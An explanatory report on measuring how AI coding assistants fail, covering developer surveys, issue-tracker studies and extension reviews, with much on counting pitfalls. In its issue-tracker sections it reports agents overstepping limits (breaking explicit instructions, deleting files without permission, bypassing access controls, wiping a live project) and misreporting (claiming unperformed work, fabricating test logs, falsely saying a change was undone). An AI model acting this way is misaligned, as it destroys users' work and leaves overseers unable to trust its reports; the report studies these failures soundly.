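# How often AI coding assistants fail in each way: what reports and code studies show

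## What is counted when AI coding failures are counted

An AI coding assistant is any AI tool that helps people write software. Nearly all of them use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. Since the early 2020s, developers and researchers have compiled many catalogues of the mistakes these assistants make. Each catalogue lists types of failure, such as incorrect logic or ignored instructions, with a count or percentage for each. The catalogues differ on which types are common, and much of the difference comes from what their compilers counted and what they divided it by.

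### Completion, chat and agents

Code completion is the oldest form of assistant. While a developer types, the tool suggests how the line or block might continue, and the developer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) gives an example in which the tool suggests `return a + b` after the opening line of a function named `add_two_numbers(a, b)`. According to *Programming by Chat* (2026), GitHub Copilot offered only code completion when it launched in 2021. It did not run code or coordinate edits across files.

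With chat, the developer asks for something in ordinary language and gets back an explanation or code. Completion uses the code near the cursor, while chat can use one or more whole files, a difference that *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes for Copilot.

A coding agent also edits files and runs commands itself, over many steps. Anthropic's guide to its own agent, *How Claude Code works*, describes a loop of gathering context, acting, and checking the result. To fix failing tests, for example, the agent might run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again.

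Developers use these tools mainly in two places. One is an integrated development environment (IDE), an editor with built-in help for running and checking code. Completion happens there, and chat and agents can run there too. The other is a command-line interface (CLI), a text window for typing commands, which many agents work from. The setting affects what information an agent has. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that Cline, an agent inside the editor VS Code, can read the editor's list of errors and warnings, which command-line agents cannot get.

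Product names no longer indicate which form of assistant a developer used. GitHub now uses the name Copilot for inline suggestions, chat, an agent mode for the IDE, a command-line agent and a cloud agent. A developer who complains that "Copilot got it wrong" may mean half a line of bad code or an agent's changes to a dozen files.

### From a failure to a figure

Suppose a developer who runs a birthday-reminder service asks an assistant for a Python function that reads dates without a year, such as "14/03". The assistant writes `datetime.strptime(text, "%d/%m")`, which calls Python's standard date parser. The function works on 365 of the 366 possible dates but crashes on "29/02", because the parser assumes the year is 1900 when none is given, and 1900 was not a leap year. A blog post, *Python* (2026), shows this kind of code accepting 1 January and failing on 29 February.

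A coding assistant's mistake becomes part of a percentage only after someone or something notices it, someone records it and assigns it a type, and someone divides the count for that type by a total. Failures, or facts about them, can be lost at every step.

It can be hard to say when an AI coding failure occurs. An assistant may write a function with a flaw that causes no trouble until a customer born on 29 February signs up. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the cause of a failure, and it is dormant if it has not yet caused an error. If the developer deletes the function before such a customer signs up, the fault never produces a failure. Catalogues of "AI coding failures" include both the faults people find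 by inspecting code, some of them dormant, and the failures people report when software crashes.

Whether the function failed also depends on what correct service would have been. The developer never mentioned leap days, so the function arguably does what the request said, but it does not do what the developer wanted. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when the specification itself described the system's job inadequately. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks at both what developers explicitly instruct and what they intend. A researcher who scores the function against a fixed set of tests, none of which includes 29 February, will mark it correct and record no failure.

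The failure could be caught by a test, a customer, the agent itself, or a colleague who reviews the pull request (a proposed change to a code repository, which maintainers review before accepting). Tests that try only 1 January and 14 March will pass. Some recent versions of Python issue a warning when such code runs, even on a harmless date, but somebody has to read it. If the surrounding program handles the error by skipping the entry, the customer gets no reminder and the developer hears nothing. This is a silent failure, meaning one that nobody notices when it happens. An agent may also test its work, find the crash and repair it before the developer looks. Whoever designs the study decides whether that counts as a failure. Tang and colleagues count only breakdowns that show up when the developer corrects the agent or objects.

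Suppose the customer complains and the developer finds the cause. If the developer simply adds a leap year to the input, which is the quickest remedy, no researcher will hear of the failure. To leave a record, the developer has to object in the chat, file an issue (an entry in a project's public list of bugs and requests), or remember the failure when answering a survey. Automatic recording helps somewhat. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result to a file on the developer's machine. But outside researchers usually depend on files that developers choose to share, and the conversation contains no complaint if the developer makes the repair directly in the editor.

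Researchers discard records too, often for good reasons. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, studied the issue trackers of three coding agents. They kept closed issues labeled as bugs, then removed duplicates, reports about obsolete versions, and reports caused by users' own mistakes. This suits a list of distinct bugs, but a crash that hit one person counts the same as a crash that a thousand people reported. Because people notice and report some types of failure far more readily than others, unreported failures and discarded records can change how failure types rank, even if the later steps introduce no errors.

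Assigning a type requires a codebook, the written definitions that people or models use to sort failures. The birthday function could plausibly go under any of three categories in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026). It misses a case, which fits the category for logic bugs, those that produce wrong output or unexpected behavior for a given input. It relies on a library default that does not suit the job, which fits the category for bugs that involve external interfaces and libraries. It also crashes on valid input, which fits the reliability category, which covers crashes and poor error handling. The crash alone does not determine the category, because one of the survey's own examples of a semantic bug, a close relative of the logic bug, is a function that stops with an error when it encounters a number instead of text.

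Two careful people can classify the same failure differently, so studies check how much the people classifying failures agree. If a record contains only "birthdays broken", the person classifying it has little choice but to use a catch-all category. The failure still counts toward the total, but its type is lost.

In single-label counting, each failure gets exactly one type, so the percentages add up to 100. In multi-label counting, the birthday crash can count as both incorrect logic and library misuse, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

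### Share, rate and exposure

The last step is division, and the choice of divisor changes the meaning of the result. A share is the part of all recorded failures that belongs to one type. A rate is the number of failures of one type per unit of use, such as per task or per user message. The amount of use during which failures could have occurred is the exposure, and it is the denominator of a rate. Two made-up assistants show how far share and rate can diverge:

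| | Exposure | All recorded failures | Incorrect logic | Share | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 1,000 tasks | 10 | 6 | 60% | 6 per 1,000 tasks |
| Assistant B | 1,000 tasks | 200 | 40 | 20% | 40 per 1,000 tasks |

Incorrect logic makes up most of A's failures and only a fifth of B's, yet a developer who switches from A to B will encounter it almost seven times as often. A failure type's share can also change because other types become more or less common. If B's makers eliminated 120 of its 160 other failures, the share of incorrect logic would rise from 20 to 50 percent, even though B would still get the logic wrong as often as before.

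Failure rates have a weakness too, because they change with the unit of exposure, such as messages or lines of code. If a chat assistant fails once in 50 messages and an agent once in 20, the agent looks worse. But one message can set an agent off on dozens of actions. If the chat assistant writes 10 lines of code per message and the agent writes 100, the chat assistant fails once in 500 lines and the agent once in 2,000. Code completion doesn't use messages, so it can't have a per-message rate. The unit matters even for the single birthday function, which counts as one faulty function out of one but fails on about one in 1,461 of the birthdays it processes, if birthdays fall evenly over a four-year cycle.

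Data on how much people used the assistant is often missing. An issue tracker doesn't record the sessions in which everything worked, so its reports alone can show what share of reported failures are of each type, but not how often each type occurs per use. Surveys commonly give the percentage of respondents who say they have run into a type of failure. Because this counts people, someone who had the problem once last year counts the same as someone who has it every morning, unless the survey also asks how often it happens.

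### Faults in code, conduct and tool

Headlines about failing AI coders run together three things that call for different remedies.

Code faults are faults in the program text that the assistant produces, such as the one in the birthday function. They include invented APIs, which are functions, attributes or library interfaces that the model calls although they do not exist, and vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. Incorrect logic, where code runs but does the wrong thing in some or all cases, is often the most troublesome kind for a reader. Some code faults never cause a failure that a user would meet. Gao and colleagues, for example, include maintainability bugs, such as a parameter that a function declares and never uses.

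An agent commits a conduct fault when it ignores an instruction, goes beyond the request, or misreports its work, whatever the quality of its code. In one case that Tang and colleagues describe, a developer wanted only to allow one database column to be empty, and the agent expanded the change into a full migration workflow. In others, the agent announces that a feature works and the developer's next message reports that it still fails. Line completion has little room for such faults because it receives no instructions beyond the code itself and gives no account of what it did. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, from September 2026, also concerns conduct. It covers a developer's report that Claude Code wiped a live project, which would be just as alarming if all the agent's code had been correct. The story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

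Tool faults are faults in the software around the model, which supplies the agent's tools and manages the text the model receives. Anthropic calls this software the harness. When it breaks, users get crashes, failed connections or commands that do nothing. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that Codex, OpenAI's agent, displayed the text of a code change instead of applying it. In another report, Claude Code failed with an error on a computer with an unsupported version of Node.js, a program it needed. The researchers count wrong answers from the model as a bug in the tool only if the tool consistently goes wrong on differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Their catalogue therefore excludes a single faulty function written by the model, however many people it affects.

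The same complaint, that a reminder failed, can come from three kinds of failure. The function may be unable to parse 29 February. The developer may have written "leap days must work" and the agent may have falsely replied that it had tested them. Or the agent may have written a correct version that the harness never saved.

In spring 2026, users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. One was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn as well. The agent had less and less record of why it had acted as it did. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices, which someone reading the conversations might well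 classify as faults in the agent's behavior. Another change, an instruction to keep responses short, combined with other prompt changes to lower the quality of the code. Anthropic also found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. It needed weeks to find the causes even with the source code, so outside researchers who have only the complaints can do little more than sort them by symptom.

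### Where the counts come from

Surveys of developers cover private work that leaves no public trace, but they capture only what people noticed and still remember. User reports, such as issues in a tracker or reviews in an extension store, often describe a problem in detail, but they omit problems that people didn't bother to report and use that went well. Session logs record the exchanges between developers and assistants, including the commands the assistant ran. They preserve instructions and objections in order and let researchers measure how much the assistant was used, but they miss flaws that surface after the session and fixes that developers make by hand without mentioning them. Researchers can also run code, read it, or put it through static analysis (automatic inspection without running it). This can reveal faults that no user has met, but code alone rarely shows whether an assistant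 followed its instructions or described its work truthfully.

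## What developers say in surveys

Most surveys give developers a list of problems, ask them to tick every one they have encountered, and report the percentage of respondents who ticked each. Ranking problems by this percentage can give a very different order from ranking them by how often they occur.

If, over a year of 230 working days, each of 100 developers had an assistant delete a file once, and ten of them ran into an invented API every working day, a survey would put file deletion at 100 percent and invented APIs at 10 percent. Yet the group would have had 100 deletions and 2,300 invented APIs.

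The percentage of developers who report having encountered a mistake also rises with use. Suppose an assistant makes a certain mistake in a fraction *p* of tasks, independently each time. The chance that a developer has encountered it at least once after *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the mistake occurs in one task out of ten, about 65 percent of developers will have encountered it after ten tasks. If it occurs in one out of a hundred, the same percentage will have encountered it after about 105 tasks, which a daily user might complete in a few weeks. A survey result of about two-thirds is therefore consistent with either a common mistake or one ten times rarer.

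### The 66 percent

The trade press often repeats one such result, from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025). Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers that runs the survey every year. In 2025 it asked participants which problems or frustrations they had encountered when using AI tools and let them select all that applied. About 64 percent of participants, or 31,476 people, answered the question. The right-hand column below shows the possible range for each figure after excluding everyone who ticked "I don't use AI tools regularly".

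| Option | All who answered | Possible range among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite | 66% | 56–86% |
| Debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming | 45.2% | 28–59% |
| I don't use AI tools regularly | 23.5% | – |
| Less confident in own problem-solving | 20% | 0–26% |
| Hard to understand how or why the code works | 16.3% | 0–21% |
| Other (write in) | 11.6% | 0–15% |
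| No problems encountered | 4% | 0–5% |

The ranges come from counting how the answers could overlap. Out of every 1,000 people who answered, 235 said they did not use AI tools regularly, which leaves 765 who did, and 660 ticked "almost right." If none of the 235 ticked it, then 660 of the 765 had met the problem, or 86 percent. If all 235 ticked it, only 425 of the 765 had, or 56 percent. Both extremes are unlikely, because someone who gave up on AI after repeated near misses may well tick both boxes, while someone who has never tried it has no reason to tick "almost right." Calculating the exact share would require only the number of people who ticked both, which the published percentages don't show.

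Even the order of the top two is not quite certain for the remaining respondents, since "almost right" could be as low as 56 percent and slower debugging as high as 59. But only a very odd pattern of answers would reverse them.

The remaining 765 are not all regular users either. In answer to a separate question, 21.5 percent said they did not use AI tools at all, and another 13.7 percent said they used them monthly or less. If everyone in both groups had ticked "I don't use AI tools regularly", around 35 percent would have chosen that option instead of 23.5, though the comparison is rough because slightly different numbers of people answered the two questions. Some occasional users evidently consider themselves regular ones, or skipped that option.

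The list distinguishes few types of failure. Slower debugging is a consequence of failures, lost confidence is an effect on the developer, and code that is hard to understand may work perfectly. The remaining option, "almost right, but not quite", could cover nearly anything short of complete nonsense, including the birthday function from the previous section, a program that works except for a call to one invented API, and a working login page with a vulnerability. No option names invented APIs or security, so a developer who wanted to report either one specifically had to type it under "Other".

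Stack Overflow's 2025 survey also asked developers when they would still want another person's help if AI could do most coding, and 61.7 percent chose "When I have ethical or security concerns about code." This doesn't measure how often assistants write insecure code, but it does show that many developers cared about security and may say so when a survey lists it as an option.

ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) calls "almost right" the dominant complaint, which is fair, though the survey offered few complaints to choose from. Dataconomy's *Developer trust in AI tools is falling, survey finds* (2025) mistakenly gives 45 percent for "almost right"; on Stack Overflow's results page, that figure is for slower debugging. Stack Overflow's own commentary gives 29 percent as the share of professional developers who believe that AI tools struggle with complex tasks, but this seems to be the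 share who rate the tools well. In the table beneath, 41.4 percent of professionals rate the tools bad or very poor at such tasks, and 29.1 percent rate them good or very good.

The 66 percent figure also dates from mid-2025, when most respondents were not yet using coding agents. About 31 percent used AI agents at work, and 14 percent used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use had reached 37 percent by April 2026 in a smaller follow-up survey. Conduct faults, such as going beyond a request or misreporting the work, mostly occur with agents, so a list that people answered largely from experience with chat and completion is weak evidence of how common those faults are.

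The 2025 survey also asked what people used agents for and whether agents had improved their productivity or their code. But its question about the challenges of agents listed only general concerns and obstacles such as cost, not specific failures. Of 28,930 people, 87 percent were concerned about the accuracy of information from AI agents, and 81 percent about the security and privacy of data. Only about a third of respondents used agents, so many of the people who were concerned did not use them. Their concerns may be well founded, but these percentages don't measure how often agents failed.

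### How trust went from 31 to 87 percent

Stack Overflow published its next results, based on 30,903 responses, in October 2026. The AI highlights on the front page of *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) and in the accompanying announcement, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), cover usage, attitudes and trust. Neither set of highlights includes a list of frustrations or a new figure to compare with the 66 percent. The highlights do show a large rise in trust, but this does not necessarily mean that failures have become rarer.

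Stack Overflow reports that more than 87 percent of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output in 2026, up from 31 percent the year before. The 2025 figure is uncertain. On the 2025 results page, 3.1 percent highly trusted the accuracy of AI output and 29.6 percent somewhat trusted it, for a total of about 33 percent. ADTmag found both 33 and 29 percent in Stack Overflow's own material. These differences are small compared with the increase of more than 50 percentage points, which followed a change in the answers people could choose.

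In 2025, respondents rated their trust on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026, they instead chose among answers describing when they trusted AI output. Of 14,304 respondents, 48.0 percent trusted it when they could easily verify it. Another 16.3 percent trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and the same percentage trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 6.6 percent trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. These four answers total 87.2 percent. Another 12.3 percent of respondents did not trust it for most work tasks.

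A developer who distrusts the assistant and therefore reads every line it writes would probably have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026, the same developer would naturally choose the answer about output that is easy to verify, which Stack Overflow counts as trust. The developer would move from distrust to trust in the headline result without changing their opinion.

The 2026 answers can just as easily show a fall in trust. If only respondents who trusted AI for many tasks, with or without important decisions, are counted as trusting it, the total is 22.9 percent, down from 33 percent in 2025. That comparison is no better than the official one, because the two years' surveys asked different questions.

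Answers to another question in the same two surveys, about attitudes to using AI tools, changed much less. The share of respondents who gave one of the two favorable answers rose from 59.7 percent in 2025 to 62.0 percent in 2026, and the share who gave an unfavorable answer rose from 20.4 to 21.5 percent. Attitude and trust are different, but it would be strange for trust to nearly triple while attitudes barely changed. The new answer options probably caused most of the jump in reported trust, though some of the increase could be real.

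Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) warns that some direct comparisons between the 2024 and 2025 surveys are "tricky", because in 2025 respondents had to say whether they did each task mostly or only partially with AI. The usage question also changed. According to Our World in Data, Stack Overflow asked until 2025 whether people used AI tools in their development process, and in 2026 it asked which kinds of tools they used in their role at work.

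In Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), about 75 percent of respondents found AI useful or very useful for implementation, and 73 percent for debugging and refactoring. These ratings don't measure how often AI fails either, because a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time may still be very useful to someone who catches the errors quickly.

### How the list picks the winner

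Sacha Greif ran the second State of Web Dev AI survey in early 2026. Respondents ranked hallucinations and inaccuracies as their top pain point with AI tools, as Greif (2026) reported in a conference talk, *The State of AI for Web Development*. Code quality came second, according to Bos and Tolinski (2026) in *54% AI-Generated and Climbing*, a podcast episode about the results.

Developers in the two surveys may be describing much the same failures, even though the results seem to differ on what goes wrong most. Stack Overflow's survey had no option for hallucinations, and "inaccuracies" is about as broad as "almost right". If an assistant writes otherwise sensible code that calls a function that doesn't exist, a developer could report it as an almost-right solution in one survey and as a hallucination in the other. The birthday function might go under inaccuracies or code quality.

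Respondents don't always understand a term the way the survey's organizer does. In Greif's survey, 49 percent said they used local AI, meaning models that run on their own hardware. Bos and Tolinski doubt that figure and suspect that many respondents didn't know what the term meant. They also noticed that some respondents wrote in "Copilot" when asked which models they used. Developers probably also differ on what "hallucination" means, with some using it for an invented API and others for any wrong answer.

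The table shows how much the survey questions differ. It includes *AI Usage* (2025), a survey by TokyoDev, a jobs site for developers in Japan, because that survey also asked for top pain points and limited people to three answers.

| Survey | What people were choosing | Some of the options | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | All problems or frustrations encountered | Almost-right solutions, slower debugging, code that is hard to understand | Almost-right solutions |
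| TokyoDev, 2025 | Up to three top pain points | Hallucination and inaccuracies, code quality, lack of context, privacy, ethics | Hallucination and inaccuracies |
| Greif, 2026 | Top pain points | Hallucinations and inaccuracies, code quality, rising costs | Hallucinations and inaccuracies |
| Same survey, separate question | General AI risks of most concern | Job loss, military use, environmental impact | Job loss |

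The last two rows come from the same survey. Asked about general risks, respondents ranked job loss first rather than a coding fault, and military use also scored high (Greif, *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*, 2026). Greif notes that people filled in the survey while the Pentagon's use of AI was in the news, so a survey's timing can affect its ranking.

Whether a survey lists an answer as an option greatly affects how many people give it. In Greif's survey, the share of people who reported using AI for code review rose from 8 to 68 percent in a year, by Tolinski's reading of the chart. Bos found this hard to believe, and Tolinski guessed that code review had previously been a write-in answer. If so, many people had probably been using AI for code review all along without typing it in. A failure type that isn't listed would be undercounted in the same way. Stack Overflow's 11.6 percent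 under "Other" may include complaints about invented APIs and insecure code, but the number of those complaints would be a poor measure of how many people had encountered either problem.

Adding an answer option can also lower the figures for the other options. Greif told the conference that hallucinations were a new item in 2026 and that nearly all the pain points below it had declined, which Greif took as a sign of improvement. But suppose 100 people each pick three answers, the maximum in TokyoDev's survey, for a total of 300 picks. If 60 of them pick a new option the next year, only 240 picks are left for the old options, which fall by a fifth on average even though nobody's experience has improved. If Greif's survey limited answers in the same way, this may explain some of the decline. The exception was rising costs, which more people chose than the year before. That increase is easier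 to believe than the declines, since a new option would have lowered that figure too.

The average share of respondents' code written by AI rose from 28 percent in 2025 to 54 percent in 2026, according to Greif's article. With almost twice as much of their code coming from AI, developers should run into more failures unless the assistants improve. If a pain point stayed level, the failure rate per line of AI-written code could therefore have fallen, and Greif's optimistic reading could still be right. The survey can't settle this because it records how respondents rank their annoyances, not how often each one happens.

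For its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Sonar collected 1,149 responses from professional developers in October 2025. In its summary, *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Sonar identifies verification as the new difficulty. Sonar sells tools that check code for faults, so it may have a commercial reason to ask about verification. It may well be right, since respondents to a survey by Stack Overflow, which has no code checker to sell, also complained about the time they spent debugging. But a vendor chooses which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline, so its findings carry more weight where a survey with no such interest agrees.

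### Who answers

All these surveys depend on people who choose to take them. Our World in Data points out that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. This could skew the answers about AI considerably. Developers who keep getting bad answers from a chatbot have more reason to visit Stack Overflow than those who now take every question to one, so the survey may overstate the problems. It could also understate them if people who are enthusiastic about new tools are more willing to fill in surveys about them.

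Greif's survey had 7,258 respondents, and its organizers expect the "AI" in its name to attract people who already use and care about AI (introduction to the results, reprinted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, 2026). Sonar, which makes code checkers, invited its own user community as well as other developers. People in that community may be pickier than most about faulty code, and perhaps better at finding it.

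A large sample does not fix any of these problems. If Stack Overflow had drawn its 31,476 respondents at random from all developers, chance alone would rarely have moved the 66 percent by more than half a point. For Sonar's 1,149 respondents, the equivalent would be about three points. These margins cover only random sampling error. If the respondents are not representative of developers, surveying more people in the same way makes the result more precise but does not remove the bias.

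Weighting can correct part of the problem by counting answers from underrepresented groups more and answers from overrepresented groups less. JetBrains, which makes code editors, surveyed 24,534 developers between April and June 2025 and says in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) that it used weighting.

TokyoDev's results show why weighting by gender can matter. Ethical concerns were a top pain point for 36 percent of the women and 19 percent of the men. If another survey found the same percentages and half its respondents were women, its overall figure would be 27.5 percent. If only one in ten developers in the wider population were a woman, weighting would lower that figure to 20.7 percent. Where respondents can choose only three pain points, weighting also affects the figures for coding faults, because someone who chooses ethics has one fewer choice left for code quality.

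To do this, though, the organizer has to know each group's true size. Official statistics or other surveys can give a reasonable estimate of how many developers live in each country. They are much less likely to show how many developers let an agent write most of their code, or how many gave up on assistants after a bad month. These traits are the most likely to affect answers about AI failures.

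Weighting also assumes that the people who answered resemble the people in their group who did not. If developers in Brazil answered mainly because an assistant had just caused them problems, giving their answers more weight would exaggerate how often assistants fail.

Weighting survey responses cannot recover failures that respondents had no way to report. If the list of failures has no option for invented APIs, nobody in any group can select it. Developers also can't report bugs they don't know about, such as a birthday function that silently skips customers born on 29 February.

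## What users report in issue trackers and reviews

Developers can describe any failure in a bug report or review, including ones nobody thought to list. But they usually write to get something fixed or to advise other users, so they have little reason to report a failure when doing so would achieve nothing.

### Who files an issue, and why

Several makers of coding agents keep a public issue tracker on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Users can open an issue, others can comment on it, and the maintainers close it when they consider it finished. Many issues do not concern failures. According to GitHub's *About issues*, people use them for bug reports, new features, ideas and anything else they want to write down or discuss with their team.

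Projects can give reporters a form, which GitHub calls an issue template. Cline's *Report bug* template covers what happened, what the user expected, how to reproduce the problem and which errors appeared. Users can easily provide these details when a tool fails at startup with the same error every time. They are much harder to provide for the birthday function that crashes on 29 February, because the model may write a correct version the next time somebody makes the same request, and there is no error message to copy until the function handles a customer born on a leap day.

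Reporting a bad function would also do the developer little good, because the toolmaker can't fix code in a private project and the developer can fix it in a minute. A broken login is worth reporting because the toolmaker can fix it for every user in the next update. Issue trackers therefore capture tool faults far more reliably than bad code, even if bad code causes more trouble overall.

The public tracker may not include every tool fault either. Anthropic's *Claude Code*, the introductory page of the agent's public repository, lists two ways to report a bug, filing a GitHub issue or using a command inside the program.

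### Bugs in three coding agents

Zhang and colleagues studied the issue trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They took issues that maintainers had labeled as bugs and closed by 12 December 2025, then removed duplicates and other unsuitable reports, as described earlier.

| | All issues | Closed bugs | Bugs studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,804 | 3,536 | 2,343 |
| Codex | 3,883 | 1,897 | 1,192 |
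| Gemini CLI | 7,988 | 618 | 329 |

About 61 percent of the 3,864 bugs studied come from Claude Code, so the combined percentages describe that tool more than the other two. Closed bugs make up 49 percent of all issues for Codex but 8 percent for Gemini CLI. This gap probably reflects how maintainers label and close issues more than how often the tools break.

Leaving out open issues may also disproportionately remove complaints about the model. Maintainers can close a report about a broken keyboard shortcut once they release a fix, but no single fix will stop a model from making logic errors.

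The researchers built their categories from 200 randomly chosen bugs per tool. Three of the researchers read these 600 reports and grouped similar ones until no major new group appeared. They then labeled the remaining bugs, adding categories where the existing ones didn't fit. They gave each bug one category for its type, one for its root cause, one for the symptom the user saw, and one for its location in the tool.

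| Dimension | Largest category | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Functionality, 67.0% | Usability and interface, 17.9% | Compatibility, 7.6% |
| Root cause | API and integration errors, 21.4% | Configuration and setup, 15.9% | User interaction and interface, 11.1% |
| Symptom | API and server communication, 18.3% | Terminal problems, 14.0% | Command execution, 12.7% |
| Location | Passing requests to tools and services, 37.6% | Running commands, 25.0% | User interface, 16.3% |

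The 67 percent for functionality is not very informative, because the category covers almost any core feature that doesn't work as intended. The root causes are more specific. API, integration and configuration errors together account for 37.3 percent of the bugs. They include expired access keys, wrong folder paths and failed installations, all of which can occur before the model writes any code.

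An API, or application programming interface, is a set of requests that one program can make of another. The API errors that lead the list of symptoms are mostly failed requests from the tool to a remote service, such as the one that runs the model. They are different from invented APIs, which are mistakes in the code that a model writes. Of the 708 bugs in the API error category, 403 involved an explicit error code from the service, 124 a connection problem or timeout, and 90 a usage limit. The remaining 91 were blocked requests or mismatches between the data that the tool and the service expected.

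Zhang and colleagues list references to nonexistent features or APIs as the root cause of 22 bugs, or 0.6 percent. The wider category for the model's logic and behavior contains 385 bugs, or 10.0 percent, including 145 cases of ignored instructions and 122 of incorrect output.

These figures are low partly because the researchers don't count an ordinary wrong answer from the model as a bug. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that developers report failures that block their work but tolerate or correct poor output that doesn't, which would lower the figures further. Their conclusion that most bugs come from engineering problems rather than the model's reasoning is sound for the bugs they studied, but it doesn't show that engineering problems cause most of the trouble developers have with these tools.

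The three tools can't be compared on these shares either. The model's logic and behavior account for 15 percent of the Codex bugs and 7 percent of the Claude Code bugs. Codex may have made more such mistakes, or Claude Code may have had more connection and configuration bugs, which would make the model's share smaller.

### Incidents that did damage

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked for what they call operational safety failures, meaning unintended harm during ordinary use with no attacker involved. They started with 19 systems and dropped six because tool-level and usage problems, such as interface bugs, dominated those systems' issue trackers. Zhang and colleagues had set out to study these same problems.

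The remaining 13 repositories, including Claude Code's, had 16,586 issues. Three language models voted on which might describe a safety failure and selected 789. Al Hasan and two annotators then read these and removed setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and functional bugs with no operational impact, which left 547 incidents.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 33 risk types that they derived from the incidents and from 185 research papers. One incident can have several risk types, so the shares below overlap.

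| Risk type | What the agent did | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint and instruction violation | Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operations | Permanently deleted code, data or files without permission | 134 | 24.5% |
| Authorization bypass | Got around access controls | 100 | 18.3% |
| Contextual forgetting | Lost track of the project's state or earlier constraints | 89 | 16.3% |
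| Deception | Claimed, without evidence, to have done something | 86 | 15.7% |
| Fabrication | Produced false evidence, such as an invented test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| False assurance | Confidently presented flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| API hallucination | Called functions that do not exist in a real library | 10 | 1.8% |

Al Hasan and Biswas list deception as the fourth of the top threats, but contextual forgetting has a slightly higher count in their own data. They use "deception" to describe a pattern in the agent's output and make no claim about the agent's intentions.

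In one report, a developer had told Claude to add new code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It then claimed to have undone the change when it had not. It also added a library that didn't work in production, causing a crash that required an emergency rollback. The researchers cite this report as an example of both instruction violation and deception.

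The three largest shares add up to 83 percent, but because of such overlaps, the proportion of incidents with at least one of the three types could be anywhere from 40 to 83 percent.

Dividing the 547 incidents by the 16,586 issues gives 3.3 percent, but this is not an incident rate, because the number of tasks the agents performed is unknown. Many of the issues don't concern failures, and another 16,586 feature requests would have halved the figure without any change in how the agents behaved. The incident count is also uncertain, since the researchers preferred missing poorly documented incidents to including false ones.

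Trends in the number of incidents are similarly hard to interpret. Incidents from July 2025 received 100 risk labels, about twice the 47 for June. Agents may have become more dangerous that summer, or more people may have started using them.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents, or 60 percent, as high or critical in severity. The share is this high partly because they excluded functional bugs without operational impact. Users also choose which failures to report. Suppose that agents get the logic wrong 10,000 times and wrongly delete files ten times. If users report one in a thousand logic errors and half of the deletions, the tracker receives ten reports of bad logic and five of deleted files. Logic errors then look only twice as common as deletions, although they were a thousand times as common. The researchers acknowledge that trackers lean toward visible, severe failures.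 Session logs, discussed in the next section, are a better source on everyday damage.

Most silent failures don't produce a bill, and even those that do can go unnoticed for months. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset of only 35 megabytes. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

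More than 65 percent of the incidents happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude from this that letting an agent change a codebase makes a serious failure much more likely. That is plausible, since an agent needs write access to wipe a disk. But the 65 percent is weak evidence for it, because developers may use agents more for these tasks than for others. Later in the paper, they warn that they can't estimate the probability of failure per task.

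A report also rarely contains enough to show whether the model or the software around it was at fault. Al Hasan and Biswas looked more closely at 15 incidents and attributed nine to the model and six to the surrounding software. Fifteen incidents are too few to estimate the split in the other 532, but they suggest that an agent's apparent disobedience is sometimes a tool fault. Zhang and colleagues inferred the location of each bug from the reports without reproducing it. They attribute many failures to hidden errors or missing feedback from earlier commands, and say people can wrongly blame the model for such failures when the tool doesn't give clear feedback.

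### Reviews in an extension store

Users of the VS Code editor install assistants from the Visual Studio Code Marketplace, where they can leave a star rating and a comment. In November 2024, Lyu, Yang and colleagues searched the marketplace's 66,053 extensions and identified 1,085 as AI assistants (*"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants*, 2025).

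The researchers chose the 30 assistants with the most installations and added two others that had more than 100 reviews. These 32 had 5,908 reviews in total. After discarding reviews with fewer than ten words, they read a random sample of 361.

Their taxonomy has eight broad categories, divided into 16 subcategories and 62 specific labels. Five of the eight came from earlier research on app reviews: functionality, usability, dependability, supportability and performance. After 150 reviews, the researchers found these didn't capture people's general impressions, so they added categories for general experience, pricing and comparison with other tools. A review can have several labels, each marked as liked, disliked or neutral.

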